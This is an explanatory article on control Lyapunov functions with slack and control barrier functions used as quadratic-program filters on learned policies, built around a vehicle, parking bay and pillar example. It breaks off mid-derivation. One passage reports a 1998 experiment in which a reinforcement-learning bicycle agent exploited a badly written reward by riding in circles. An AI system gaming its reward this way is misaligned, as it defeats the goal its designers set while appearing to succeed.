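# Control Lyapunov functions with slack for steering learned policies to a target set, and their combination with control barrier functions

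## Background: target sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Control theory studies how to choose a machine's inputs, such as motor torques or steering commands, so that the machine does what its designers want. One of its tools is the control Lyapunov function (CLF), a number computed from the machine's present condition. It is zero where the machine should end up and positive everywhere else, and when it is positive, some available input can always reduce it. A control barrier function (CBF) is the counterpart for safety. It is positive while the machine is clear of danger, and some input can always keep it from dropping below zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists uses of CBFs in cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots.

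Both tools can also correct a learned policy, which is a map from the machine's state to its input obtained by training rather than design. Such a policy usually has no proof that it will bring the machine to its goal. The CLF and the CBF set conditions on the policy's output. Many times a second, a computer solves a small optimisation problem that changes the output if it violates these conditions.

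### A vehicle, a bay and a pillar

A vehicle in a yard is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its state $x$ is the list of numbers that determines how it will move next, here just its position $(x_1, x_2)$ in metres. Its input $u = (u_1, u_2)$ is the velocity that the wheels, which can roll in any direction, contribute at each moment. The yard slopes, so the vehicle also creeps along the $x_1$ axis at 0.5 metres per second when the wheels contribute nothing. It has to end up in a circular bay of radius 1 m around the origin and remain there; the bay is the target set. A pillar of radius 1 m stands with its centre 3 m along the $x_1$ axis, and every position outside it belongs to the safe set. (The pillar's radius includes the vehicle's own half-width, so the vehicle counts as a point.)

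The vehicle's motion has the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $f$ is the motion without any input, the constant creep $(0.5, 0)$, and $g$ converts the input $u$ into motion. For this vehicle, $g$ is the identity matrix. Systems of this form are called control-affine. Both $f$ and $g$ may depend on the state in complicated ways, but doubling $u$ always doubles its contribution. This restriction still allows common models such as the standard equations of a robot arm, where torque enters linearly, and a car-like vehicle whose inputs are forward speed and turning rate.

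A schedule of inputs planned in advance would fail if the slope were steeper than expected. Feedback avoids this because the controller keeps measuring the state $x$ and computes each input from it as $u = k(x)$. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the benefit as converting some kinds of uncertainty into errors that the controller can observe. A learned policy $\pi(x)$ is feedback in this sense, but there is a problem with what its training rewards.

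### Why a trained policy can miss its target

Such a policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that this objective does not encode stability or constraints. Designers have to write them into the costs, and even then the policy may violate them during learning.

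A learned policy may circle instead of reaching its target. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward whenever it drove towards the goal.

That reward was badly written, but a sensible one can leave a gap too. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set distance behind another, penalising the square of the spacing error together with control effort and jerkiness. The policy settled 0.27 m off target. A numerical optimiser using the same reward came within a thousandth of a millimetre, yet the two total penalties were 9.24 and 9.12,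 little more than one per cent apart. Squaring explains most of this. With that experiment's weights, an error of 0.27 m adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty per time step, so training gains almost nothing by removing it. Penalising the absolute error instead cut the gap to 3 mm but made the acceleration jump about. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) also reports a small offset. Its policy for positioning the plasma in a fusion device followed the commanded path with a slight undershoot.

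Other policies never settle. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three training algorithms on one industrial control benchmark. One algorithm's policy converged smoothly to the setpoint and another's reached it erratically, while the DDPG policy switched its input between extremes and kept oscillating.

Even an optimal policy can drift away from the target. Most training methods multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so nearer rewards count for more. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a linear system with two state variables whose exactly optimal controller is unstable for every $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 0.12. The proof that the optimal cost falls over time applies to a modified system in which each step shrinks by a factor $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and a controller that stabilises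 this system may not stabilise the real one. Practitioners normally choose $\gamma$ much nearer 1, and stability is certain once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the system. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar threshold for nonlinear systems, along with a limit on how far a policy may fall short of the optimum and still stabilise the system. A designer who has only a trained network rarely knows this threshold or this limit.

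### Stability and the control Lyapunov function

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and exponentially stable if their distance to it shrinks at least as fast as some decaying exponential. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. A proof of convergence from one part of the state space does not establish convergence from the rest.

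A parking bay is not a point, and nobody minds where inside it the vehicle stops. Albertini and Sontag, in *Continuous Control-Lyapunov Functions for Asymptotically Controllable Time-Varying Systems*, deal with this by using $|x|_A$, the distance from $x$ to a closed set $A$. Convergence to the set then means

$$|x(t)|_A \le \beta(|x(0)|_A,\, t),$$

where $\beta$ grows with the initial distance and falls to zero as time passes. The one bound covers both halves of the definition: a vehicle that starts close stays close, and its distance from the set vanishes in the end. Some input must also be able to hold the state inside the set. In the bay, $u = (-0.5, 0)$ does so by cancelling the creep.

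Checking that bound directly would mean solving the equations of motion from every starting state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in the nineteenth century: look for a function $V$ that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory, as the energy of a pendulum falls under friction. His method assumes that the inputs are already settled. If they are still open, it is enough that at every state some input makes $V$ fall. So $V$ is a CLF if, at every state under consideration, some $u$ satisfies

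$$L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)\,u \le -c\,V(x)$$

for a fixed $c > 0$. The left side is only the rate of change of $V$, split in two. $L_f V$, the Lie derivative of $V$ along $f$, is the rate at which $V$ would change with the input at zero. $L_g V$ holds one number for each input, the amount that one unit of that input adds to the rate.

For the vehicle, $V$ is the squared distance to the bay, and $c = 0.5$. At the position $(9, 0)$ the distance is 8 m and $V = 64$. Moving outward raises $V$ by 16 per metre, so the creep gives $L_f V = 8$, while $L_g V = (16, 0)$. The condition is then $8 + 16u_1 \le -32$, or $u_1 \le -2.5$. The wheels must drive towards the bay at 2.5 metres per second or more, and the slope cancels 0.5 of this. The condition does not restrict sideways velocity here. If the inequality holds throughout the motion, then $V(t) \le V(0)e^{-ct}$, and the distance falls from 8 m to less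 than 0.7 m after ten seconds and less than 6 cm after twenty.

A CLF guarantees a suitable input at each state, but showing that these inputs form a usable feedback law takes a further argument. Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, proved that a smooth CLF exists exactly when the system can be stabilised by continuous feedback that may use "relaxed" controls. These controls in effect blend several inputs by switching between them very fast. Control-affine systems do not need this blending. Rifford notes that many systems outside this class have a smooth CLF but no continuous stabilising feedback.

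Artstein's proof established that the feedback law exists without giving a recipe for it. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied one. For a single input, write $a = L_f V$ and $b = L_g V$, and set

$$k(x) = -\frac{a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^4}}{b}$$

where $b \neq 0$, and $k(x) = 0$ where $b = 0$. Substituting this input gives $dV/dt = a + bk = -\sqrt{a^2 + b^4}$, which is negative everywhere except at the target. Where $b = 0$ the input has no effect on $V$, but there the definition of a CLF already forces $a$ to be negative. The law is smooth away from the target. It is continuous at the target as well if $V$ has what Sontag calls the small control property, meaning that close to the target, arbitrarily small inputs are enough to make $V$ fall. The formula places no limit on the size of the input, and it makes $V$ fall without fixing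 the rate $c$. Sontag's target was a point; in the same year Praly, d'Andréa-Novel and Coron (1989), in *Lyapunov Design of Stabilizing Controllers*, used a CLF to make a bounded set around the resting point attractive.

None of this guarantees that a smooth CLF exists. Albertini and Sontag stress that some systems can reach their target from every state but have only a continuous CLF, not a smooth one. The textbook case is a vehicle that steers like a car and must arrive at one exact position and heading. It has no smooth CLF because it fails Brockett's condition, which Hirschorn describes in *Lower Bounded Control-Lyapunov Functions* as a topological obstruction to smooth stabilising feedback. The vehicle in the yard does not have this problem because its wheels roll in any direction.

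### The control barrier function

*Physical AI* points out that a stable robot may still pass through an obstacle on its way to the goal. The vehicle at $(9, 0)$ would pass through the pillar, which stands on the straight line to the bay. Let $h(x)$ be the vehicle's clearance, defined as its distance to the pillar's surface, with a minus sign inside the pillar. The safe set is the set of states with $h(x) \ge 0$. The vehicle is safe if this set is forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it.

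In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that, if the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, such a set is forward invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any boundary point. For a controller this comes too late, since the condition takes effect only once the vehicle touches the pillar. Earlier barrier methods therefore required that $h$ never decrease anywhere. That is safe, but it forbids the vehicle to come any closer to the pillar than it already is, even from across the yard. The definition that Ames and colleagues set out relaxes this. The function $h$ is a CBF if at every state under consideration some admissible $u$ satisfies

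$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the vehicle may approach the pillar at up to 2.5 m/s when the clearance is 5 m, 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m, and zero at the surface. The clearance therefore stays at or above $h(0)e^{-0.5t}$, which approaches zero without crossing it. A steeper $\alpha$ lets the vehicle brake later and harder.

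The theorem behind this requires a Lipschitz continuous feedback law as well as the gradient condition on $h$. It also covers states outside the safe set, where $h$ is negative. The right side of the inequality is then positive, so $h$ must increase, and a vehicle pushed out of the set by noise or a modelling error moves back toward it. The converse also holds for closed and bounded safe sets. If any control law keeps such a set forward invariant, then $h$ satisfies the CBF condition on it for some $\alpha$, so requiring a CBF is no more restrictive than requiring invariance.

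### Two inequalities in one quadratic program

Safety means that the state never enters certain regions, while convergence means that it ends up in a particular one. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, where safety means that bad things do not happen and its counterpart, liveness, means that good things eventually do. Neither implies the other. For example, a vehicle that counteracts the slope and stands still forever is safe but never parks. A single instant inside the pillar violates safety permanently, whereas a minute's detour away from the bay only delays convergence if the vehicle arrives afterwards.

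The CLF and the CBF turn both requirements into inequalities that a controller can check at every instant and enforce with a quadratic program. A quadratic program is the problem of minimizing a quadratic cost over the vectors that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If the cost is bowl-shaped and at least one vector satisfies the inequalities, there is exactly one solution, and standard software finds it quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, report such controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

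The controller has already measured $x$ when it solves the problem, so $V$, $h$ and their Lie derivatives are known numbers. The only unknown, $u$, appears to the first power, which makes both conditions linear constraints. With two inputs, each constraint restricts $u$ to one side of a straight line. The cost can be $\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - \pi(x)\|^2$, half the squared distance from the learned policy's output, so that the solution is the permitted input closest to that output. If $u$ entered the dynamics through a square or a sine, the permitted inputs could form a curved or disconnected region, and the problem would be much harder to solve in a few milliseconds.

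At $(9, 0)$ the CLF condition is $u_1 \le -2.5$ and the CBF condition is $u_1 \ge -3$. If the policy outputs $(-2, 0)$, the program returns $(-2.5, 0)$. At $(5, 0)$, with 1 m of clearance left, the conditions become $u_1 \le -1.5$ and $u_1 \ge -1$, and no input satisfies both. The usual remedy is a slack variable $\delta$ that loosens the CLF inequality, so that $V$ may fall more slowly or rise while the vehicle keeps clear of the pillar.

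## How a Lyapunov constraint with slack steers a learned policy

Slack is useful even without the pillar, because motors have limits. This example leaves the pillar out for now and keeps the vehicle, the slope and the bay. At $(9, 0)$ the CLF condition requires the wheels to drive at 2.5 m/s or more towards the bay. If they can manage only 2 m/s, no admissible input satisfies the condition, and a program that enforced it strictly would have no solution. With slack, the vehicle drives at its full 2 m/s, and $V$ falls at 24 per second instead of 32. The idea comes from walking robots. Ames and colleagues trace their program to experiments on a two-legged robot, which led to the observation that the CLF condition is linear in the joint torques. *Control Lyapunov Functions for Compliant Hybrid Zero Dynamic Walking* (2021) adds a heavily penalised relaxation when the same program includes torque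 limits or foot friction.

### The program and its solution

At each instant the computer solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12\|u-\pi(x)\|^2+\tfrac12 p\,\delta^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_fV+L_gV\,u+cV\le\delta .$$

The new second term penalizes slack, and the weight $p$ sets how heavily slack is penalized relative to departures from the policy. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a close variant built around a reference input, "often designed without any regard to constraints", which describes a trained network well. That version also requires $\delta\ge 0$. The requirement would change nothing here, since negative slack incurs the same penalty as positive slack and only makes the inequality stricter.

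The solution depends on how far the policy's own output violates the CLF condition:

$$F = L_fV+L_gV\,\pi+cV .$$

If $F\le 0$, the choice $u=\pi$, $\delta=0$ satisfies the constraint at zero cost, so the program leaves the policy alone. If $F>0$, the constraint holds with equality at the optimum. Write $w=u-\pi$ for the correction and $\lambda$ for the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint pulls on the solution. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives $w=-\lambda L_gV^\top$ and $p\delta=\lambda$. Substituting both into $F+L_gV\,w=\delta$ gives $F-\lambda\|L_gV\|^2=\lambda/p$, and therefore

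$$u=\pi-\frac{F}{1/p+\|L_gV\|^2}\,L_gV^\top,\qquad \delta=\frac{F}{1+p\|L_gV\|^2}.$$

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) derives the same expressions for $\pi=0$, as one case of a program that also contains a barrier.

With a single inequality, the controller needs only this formula and no solver. Input limits or further constraints make a solver necessary again. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 52 to 180 microseconds per step on one processor core for programs with one to eight constraints.

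The correction points along $-L_gV^\top$, the direction in which a small change of input lowers $V$ fastest. For the vehicle, the program therefore adjusts only the speed towards the bay and keeps the policy's sideways speed. At $(9,0)$, a policy output of $(-2,0)$ gives $F=8$. With $p=1$, the program returns a first component of $-2.498$ m/s, almost exactly the $-2.5$ m/s required without slack. With $p=0.01$, it returns $-2.36$ m/s, with a slack of 2.2.

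A weight that enforces the constraint strictly far from the bay can enforce it very loosely at the bay's edge. Suppose the vehicle is 10 cm outside and the policy outputs nothing. Then $\|L_gV\|^2$ is only 0.04, far below $1/p=1$, so nearly all of the violation goes into slack. The program commands a wheel speed of 2 cm/s toward the bay, while the slope carries the vehicle away at 50 cm/s. Without slack, it would command 52.5 cm/s and the vehicle would creep in.

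### Choosing V for a target set

The direct choice of Lyapunov function is one that is zero on the target set and positive outside. If a smooth function $h_G$ describes the set as $\{h_G\le 0\}$, then $\max\{0,h_G\}$ is such a function. Garg (2019), in *Control-Lyapunov and Control-Barrier Functions based Quadratic Program for Spatio-temporal Specifications*, bounds the rate of change of $h_G$ by a negative function of $\max\{0,h_G\}$. This bound is zero on the boundary, so $h_G$ cannot rise there and the state stays in the set once it has arrived. However, the condition also forbids any increase in $h_G$ inside the set, the same needless restriction that early barrier methods imposed. Dropping the condition in the interior removes this restriction.

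Often a designer has a $V$ for a point instead. The standard way to get one is to linearise the system around the resting point and solve the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, which finds the feedback with the lowest total quadratic cost. The solution contains a matrix $P$, and $V=e^\top Pe$, where $e$ is the deviation from the resting point. The sets $\{V\le r\}$ are ellipsoids. The designer picks an $r$ whose ellipsoid fits inside the target set and enforces the constraint only outside that ellipsoid. Because this $V$ comes from a linear model, the designer still has to check that it is a CLF over the whole region where the vehicle may start.

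An abrupt switch at $V=r$ can make the input jump back and forth if the policy keeps driving the state outwards. A gentler condition is $dV/dt\le -c(V-r)$, which lets $V$ rise inside the ellipsoid but limits how fast it rises near the edge. This is the CBF condition for $h=r-V$ with $\alpha(h)=ch$, so keeping a state in its target set is the same problem as keeping it in a safe set. From outside the ellipsoid, this condition only guarantees that $V$ approaches $r$, possibly without reaching it.

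### When the system arrives

Without slack, the exponential bound $V(t)\le V_0e^{-ct}$, with $V_0=V(0)$, puts the state in $\{V\le r\}$ by the time

$$T=\frac{\ln(V_0/r)}{c}.$$

If $V$ is the squared distance to the bay itself, the level is $r=0$ and the formula gives no finite time, so the vehicle may keep approaching the bay without ever entering it. Defining $V$ as the squared distance to a disc of radius 0.5 m at the centre of the bay fixes this. From $(9,0)$, $V_0=8.5^2=72.25$, and the vehicle is in the bay once $V\le 0.25$, which happens within $\ln(289)/0.5\approx 11.3$ seconds.

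*Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) proves the general version for a system that starts outside a set $\{h\ge 0\}$. It replaces $h$ with $h-r$ for some $r>0$ and requires exponential convergence to the smaller set $\{h\ge r\}$. The state then reaches the original set by time $t_f$ if $r\ge (r-h(x(0)))e^{-kt_f}$, where $k$ is the convergence rate. Solving for $t_f$ gives the same logarithm as above.

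Slack changes the inequality to $dV/dt\le -cV+\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is an upper bound on the slack along the trajectory. Multiplying by $e^{ct}$ and integrating gives

$$V(t)\le e^{-ct}V_0+\frac{\bar\delta}{c}.$$

The first term decays to zero, leaving the second. If $\bar\delta/c$ is smaller than $r$, the state still enters $\{V\le r\}$ by time $\frac1c\ln\frac{V_0-\bar\delta/c}{r-\bar\delta/c}$. If it is larger, the inequality does not guarantee arrival.

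Another way to reach a set in finite time is to demand a steeper fall near the end:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le -kV^q,\qquad 0<q<1 .$$

Under this condition, $V^{1-q}$ decreases at a rate of at least $k(1-q)$, so $V$ reaches zero by $T=V_0^{1-q}/(k(1-q))$. When $V$ is the squared distance to the bay, with $q=\tfrac12$ and $k=1$, the condition requires a closing speed of at least 0.5 m/s all the way to the edge, so the vehicle covers its 8 m in at most 16 seconds. An exponential condition would let the vehicle slow down as it approached.

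Li and colleagues note that the slope of $V^q$ is infinite at $V=0$, so tiny changes in position near the boundary cause large changes in the required speed, and the input may chatter. They add that such designs usually ignore input limits, which easily conflict with the steep speed requirement. Aiming at a smaller set with an exponential condition avoids the chattering, although the designer still has to check the input limits.

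### A system that stops short of its target

A system with one state variable shows what slack does to the final approach. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x+u,\qquad V=\tfrac12x^2,\qquad c=2,\qquad \pi=0 .$$

Left alone, the state runs away from zero, and the policy does nothing about it. Here $L_fV=x^2$, $L_gV=x$ and $F=2x^2$. Without slack the program returns $u=-2x$, so $dx/dt=-x$ and the state converges to zero. With slack the closed form gives

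$$u=-\frac{2x^3}{1/p+x^2},\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=x\,\frac{1-px^2}{1+px^2}.$$

The state now converges to $\pm1/\sqrt p$, moving inwards from farther out and outwards from closer in. Zero, the intended target, is still an equilibrium, but under the program it is unstable because the correction near it is only about $-2px^3$. This correction shrinks with the cube of the distance from zero, while the drift away from zero shrinks only in proportion to the distance. At $\pm1/\sqrt p$ the slack equals $cV=1/p$, which is just enough to allow $V$ to stay constant.

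No finite $p$ brings this state to zero, but any $p$ above 100 brings it into the set $|x|\le0.1$. At exactly 100, the state approaches the edge of the set without crossing it. Integrating the equation of motion also gives the arrival times in seconds.

| Penalty weight $p$ | Resting distance from zero | Time from $x=1$ to $x=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | never |
| 101 | 0.0995 | 6.9 s |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2.6 s |
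| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.31 s |
| no slack | 0 | 2.30 s |

Slack can thus prevent convergence to a point and still allow convergence to a set around it. The residual bound from the previous subsection leads to the same conclusion but is somewhat conservative. The slack is always below $2/p$, so $V$ ends at or below $1/p$ and $|x|$ at or below $\sqrt{2/p}$. A designer using only this bound would choose $p$ above 200, twice what the system needs.

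This also holds beyond the example if the policy is continuous, the inputs have no limits, and the vehicle starts in a bounded region $\{V\le V_0\}$. Where $L_gV=0$, the definition of a CLF forces $F\le0$, so there is no slack. Everywhere else, $\delta$ shrinks towards zero as $p$ grows. The largest slack in the region therefore goes to zero too, and for any level $r>0$ some finite $p$ brings the state into $\{V\le r\}$. Input limits break this argument, because the motors may be too weak to meet the constraint without slack, however large $p$ is.

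The $p$ needed depends heavily on the choice of $V$. In the vehicle example, suppose the policy outputs nothing and $V$ is the squared distance $d^2$ to the bay. At a standstill the slack is $\delta=cV=0.5d^2$, and the correction has size $p\delta\cdot2d=pd^3$. The vehicle stops where this correction cancels the creep of 0.5 m/s, so $d^3=0.5/p$. With $p=1$ it stops 79 cm short of the bay, and stopping within 1 cm requires $p=500{,}000$. If $V$ is instead the squared distance to the inner disc of radius 0.5 m, the vehicle only has to stop within 0.5 m of that disc, and any $p$ above 4 is enough.

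Whether slack creates an unwanted equilibrium also depends on the drift. Tan and Dimarogonas show that for $dx/dt=-x+u$ with two state variables and $V=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, no choice of $p$ creates one away from the boundary of an obstacle. The drift $-x$ already returns this system to the origin when $u=0$, so loosening the constraint does no harm there.

### Other ways to charge for slack

The quadratic penalty barely increases for the first small amount of slack, unlike a linear penalty $K\delta$ with $\delta\ge0$. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* uses the standard optimisation result that a linear penalty produces exactly zero slack if the program without slack has a solution and the penalty's weight exceeds that program's largest multiplier. In the scalar example, the multiplier is $F/\|L_gV\|^2=2$ at every state except zero, so any $K$ above 2 removes the slack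 entirely and the state converges to zero.

For the vehicle, however, every finite $K$ leaves some slack, because with the squared distance to the bay as the Lyapunov function, the multiplier grows roughly as $1/(4d)$ near the edge. The vehicle stops at $d=1/(4K)$, which is 2.5 mm for $K=100$. With the same weight in the quadratic penalty, $p=100$, it would stop at 17 cm. The disadvantage of the linear penalty is that, above the threshold, it enforces the required convergence rate in full, even where a slightly slower approach would allow a much better input.

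A third design multiplies the slack by $V$. In Garg and Panagou (2020), in *Characterization of Domain of Fixed-time Stability under Control Input Constraints*, the condition is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le-\alpha_1V^{1+1/\mu}-\alpha_2V^{1-1/\mu}+\delta_1V,\qquad \mu>1 .$$

The first power dominates far from the goal and the second dominates close to it. Without slack, the two together give a single bound on the arrival time that holds for every starting state. Outside the goal set, $V$ is positive, so for any admissible input some $\delta_1$ satisfies the inequality. The program therefore always has a solution, even under input limits.

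Slack of this kind vanishes at the target and does not keep the state away from it, but it can shrink the region of attraction. For $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\alpha$, convergence is global if the slack always stays below $2\alpha$. With larger slack, convergence is guaranteed only from starting states where $V$ is below a threshold, which falls as the slack grows. For example, with $\mu=2$ and a largest slack of $2.5\alpha$, the threshold is 0.25. Stronger motors or a later deadline reduce the slack and widen the region.

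In the scalar example, replacing $\delta$ with $\delta_1V$ in the constraint and keeping the quadratic penalty on $\delta_1$ changes the correction to $u=-2x/(1+x^2/(4p))$. The state then converges to exactly zero if it starts within $2\sqrt p$ of zero, and diverges if it starts farther away. This suits a vehicle that starts at a known distance and must dock precisely, but additive slack is preferable if the vehicle may start anywhere and the target is a large bay.

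### Experiments with reinforcement learning

*Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts such a program around a policy while it trains. It uses soft actor-critic, a training algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy so that it keeps exploring. At each step the network proposes an input, the program corrects it, and the machine executes the corrected input. The algorithm then learns from the executed input and its outcome. The program's objective penalises distance from the network's proposal, abrupt changes of input, and slack, which has a linear penalty with weight $10^8$. With a weight that large, slack should appear almost only where the actuator limits leave no alternative. The required rate of decrease also adapts, and is meant to tighten when unmodelled forces disturb the system and relax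 when things go well.

One simulated task was to bring a nonlinear system with two state variables to the origin, with inputs between $-10$ and 10. The other was to turn a satellite to a commanded orientation using three torques between $-0.5$ and 0.5. The first comparison, with five runs per task, compared an LQR-based $V$ with a plain sum of squares. The costs hardly differed on the two-variable system, but the LQR-based function gave notably lower costs on the satellite.

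The formulas suggest why. For a satellite at rest in the wrong orientation, the sum of squares of orientation error and angular velocity has $L_gV=0$, so no torque can make the sum fall at that instant. The sum therefore fails the definition of a CLF there, and the program makes no correction. The LQR-based function contains products of orientation error and angular velocity, which give the torques an immediate effect on $V$. On the two-variable system, the drift lowers the sum of squares wherever the input cannot, so the choice of function matters less.

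With deliberate errors in the model, the adaptive rate clearly lowered the average cost and its spread on the two-variable system, with a smaller improvement on the satellite. These experiments don't test Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their method outperforms other leading algorithms, because they compare only versions of the method with one another. They show which parts of the design help, but not how much the CLF adds to ordinary soft actor-critic.

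*Safe reinforcement learning for aerospace control via model-relaxed lyapunov stability* (2026) develops a method of the same name and compares it with the kind of baseline that was missing. The method learns the unmodelled forces during operation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and widens the safety margin where that uncertainty is large. The abstract reports that the method is safer, more robust and faster to converge than both conventional CLF control and baseline reinforcement learning.

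*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) corrects a policy's output in much the same way, on a machine with a single input. It uses a contraction metric instead of $V$ to measure whether neighbouring trajectories draw together. The program solves for the smallest correction $\Delta u$ that satisfies one inequality, $a\,\Delta u\le b$, without slack. Of the eight state variables, only the force error enters this inequality, so it does not directly constrain the other seven.

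A CLF can also shape the reward during training without being used at deployment. In *CLF-RL*, Li, Olkin and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to follow reference walking motions. Their reward increases as the tracking error $V$ decreases, and a further term penalises the policy when $V$ does not fall at the required rate. They estimate $dV/dt$ from successive values of $V$, so the reward needs no formula for the robot's dynamics. The baseline was a policy trained with a hand-tuned reward.

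In simulation, Li and colleagues randomly shifted the torso's centre of mass horizontally by up to 5 cm in fifty trials, and the CLF-trained policies varied less than the baseline. These policies also tracked speed more accurately than the baseline with 8 kg of added weight. On the real robot, a backpack holding 1.765 or 3.55 kg made practically no difference to the CLF-trained policy, while the baseline drifted off course with the heavier load and hit a table. The CLF-trained robot also walked a quarter of a mile outdoors without a failure.

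Part of this advantage may come from the reference motions, which the baseline did not have. In a separate test that isolated the condition on the rate of decrease, the robot held the commanded speed more closely with the condition than with the tracking reward alone, but both policies followed the command reasonably well. *Chasing Stability* (Olkin, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to running, with both feet off the ground at once during each stride, on a treadmill and outdoors.

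*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) gives these rewards some theoretical support. It takes the cost per step to be $\beta V$ plus $\rho$ times any violation of the required decrease, and proves that the optimal policy makes the target exponentially stable, at least from nearby states. In this basic form the result holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, whereas an optimal policy for an ordinary quadratic cost can be unstable when the discount factor is small. The results differ because the cost here contains $V$ itself, which some input can shrink at every step. The weight $\rho$ does not appear in the bound, so the proof would work without the penalty on slow decrease. This is consistent with the humanoid test, where most of the benefit came from the tracking reward.

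For practical rewards, which also penalise effort and level off for large errors, the proof needs an extra condition on the constants, which again favours a discount factor close to 1. Training never finds the exact optimum, but if the learned policy's output stays within a fixed distance of the optimal one and the controlled system responds smoothly, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on that distance. As a check, Olkin and colleagues trained a policy to bring a point mass to rest at the origin, and its trajectories from 2,000 sampled starting states stayed within the theoretical bound.

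## The view that safety is fixed and convergence may yield

At $(5,0)$ in the yard, with the pillar back in place, the CLF condition requires the wheels to drive towards the bay at 1.5 m/s or more, while the CBF condition permits at most 1 m/s. In their 2016 paper on quadratic programs, Ames and colleagues settle such conflicts in advance by adding slack to the CLF inequality and keeping the CBF inequality hard. The vehicle then drives at 1 m/s and reaches the bay later, if at all. Tan and Dimarogonas list cruise control, walking robots and teams of robots among the applications of this scheme.

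### From torque limits to safety limits

The scheme goes back to a problem with motor torque. Galloway, Sreenath and colleagues (2013), in *Torque Saturation in Bipedal Robotic Walking*, worked with MABEL, a two-legged robot with five links and point feet. A CLF controller had already made it walk, but the software capped computed torques at a preset limit, and the torque computed for one motor was at times more than four times its limit. A motor at its limit no longer responds to growing errors, so the robot often missed the convergence rate that the CLF was supposed to guarantee.

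Galloway and colleagues moved the torque limits into the computation. Their program minimises control effort subject to those limits and the CLF inequality, which has a heavily penalised slack. If one motor reaches its limit, the program can use the other three to make up part of the loss. In one version the torque limits also have slack, penalised more heavily than the CLF's, and in another they are hard constraints. The solver needed a few hundred microseconds, which was fast enough for 1,000 updates a second on the robot.

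In simulations with four sets of limits, tracking errors grew gradually as the limits tightened, but the gait became unstable under one set. *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (2020) warns of the same risk from relaxing the CLF condition, and derives sufficient conditions for the walking cycle to stay exponentially stable despite the relaxation.

Ames and colleagues replaced the torque limits with a CBF constraint. Both are linear inequalities on the input that take precedence over convergence, although torque limits describe the motor and a CBF can represent an obstacle such as a pillar.

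### The joint program and its four cases

With a learned policy in the cost, the computer solves at each instant

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \tfrac12\|u-\pi(x)\|^2+\tfrac12p\,\delta^2$$

subject to

$$L_fV+L_gV\,u+cV\le\delta,\qquad L_fh+L_gh\,u+\alpha(h)\ge0 .$$

Only the first inequality contains $\delta$. Tan and Dimarogonas solve the program for $\pi=0$ and then bring in a nominal controller by treating $f+g\pi$ as the drift and $u-\pi$ as the input. The solution depends on two numbers. One is $F$, the amount by which the policy's output violates the CLF condition. The other is its margin in the CBF condition,

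$$H=L_fh+L_gh\,\pi+\alpha(h),$$

which is negative when the policy's output is unsafe.

If $F\le0$ and $H\ge0$, neither constraint is active, and the program returns $u=\pi$ with no slack. At $(9,0)$ this happens whenever the policy drives towards the bay at 2.5 to 3 m/s.

When **only the CLF constraint is active**, the policy is too slow or heads the wrong way, and the pillar is too far away to affect the result. The program corrects the policy's output along $-L_gV^\top$, as it would without a barrier, provided that the corrected input also meets the CBF condition.

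**Only the CBF constraint active.** Here the policy makes enough progress but approaches the pillar too fast, and the program returns

$$u=\pi-\frac{H}{\|L_gh\|^2}\,L_gh^\top .$$

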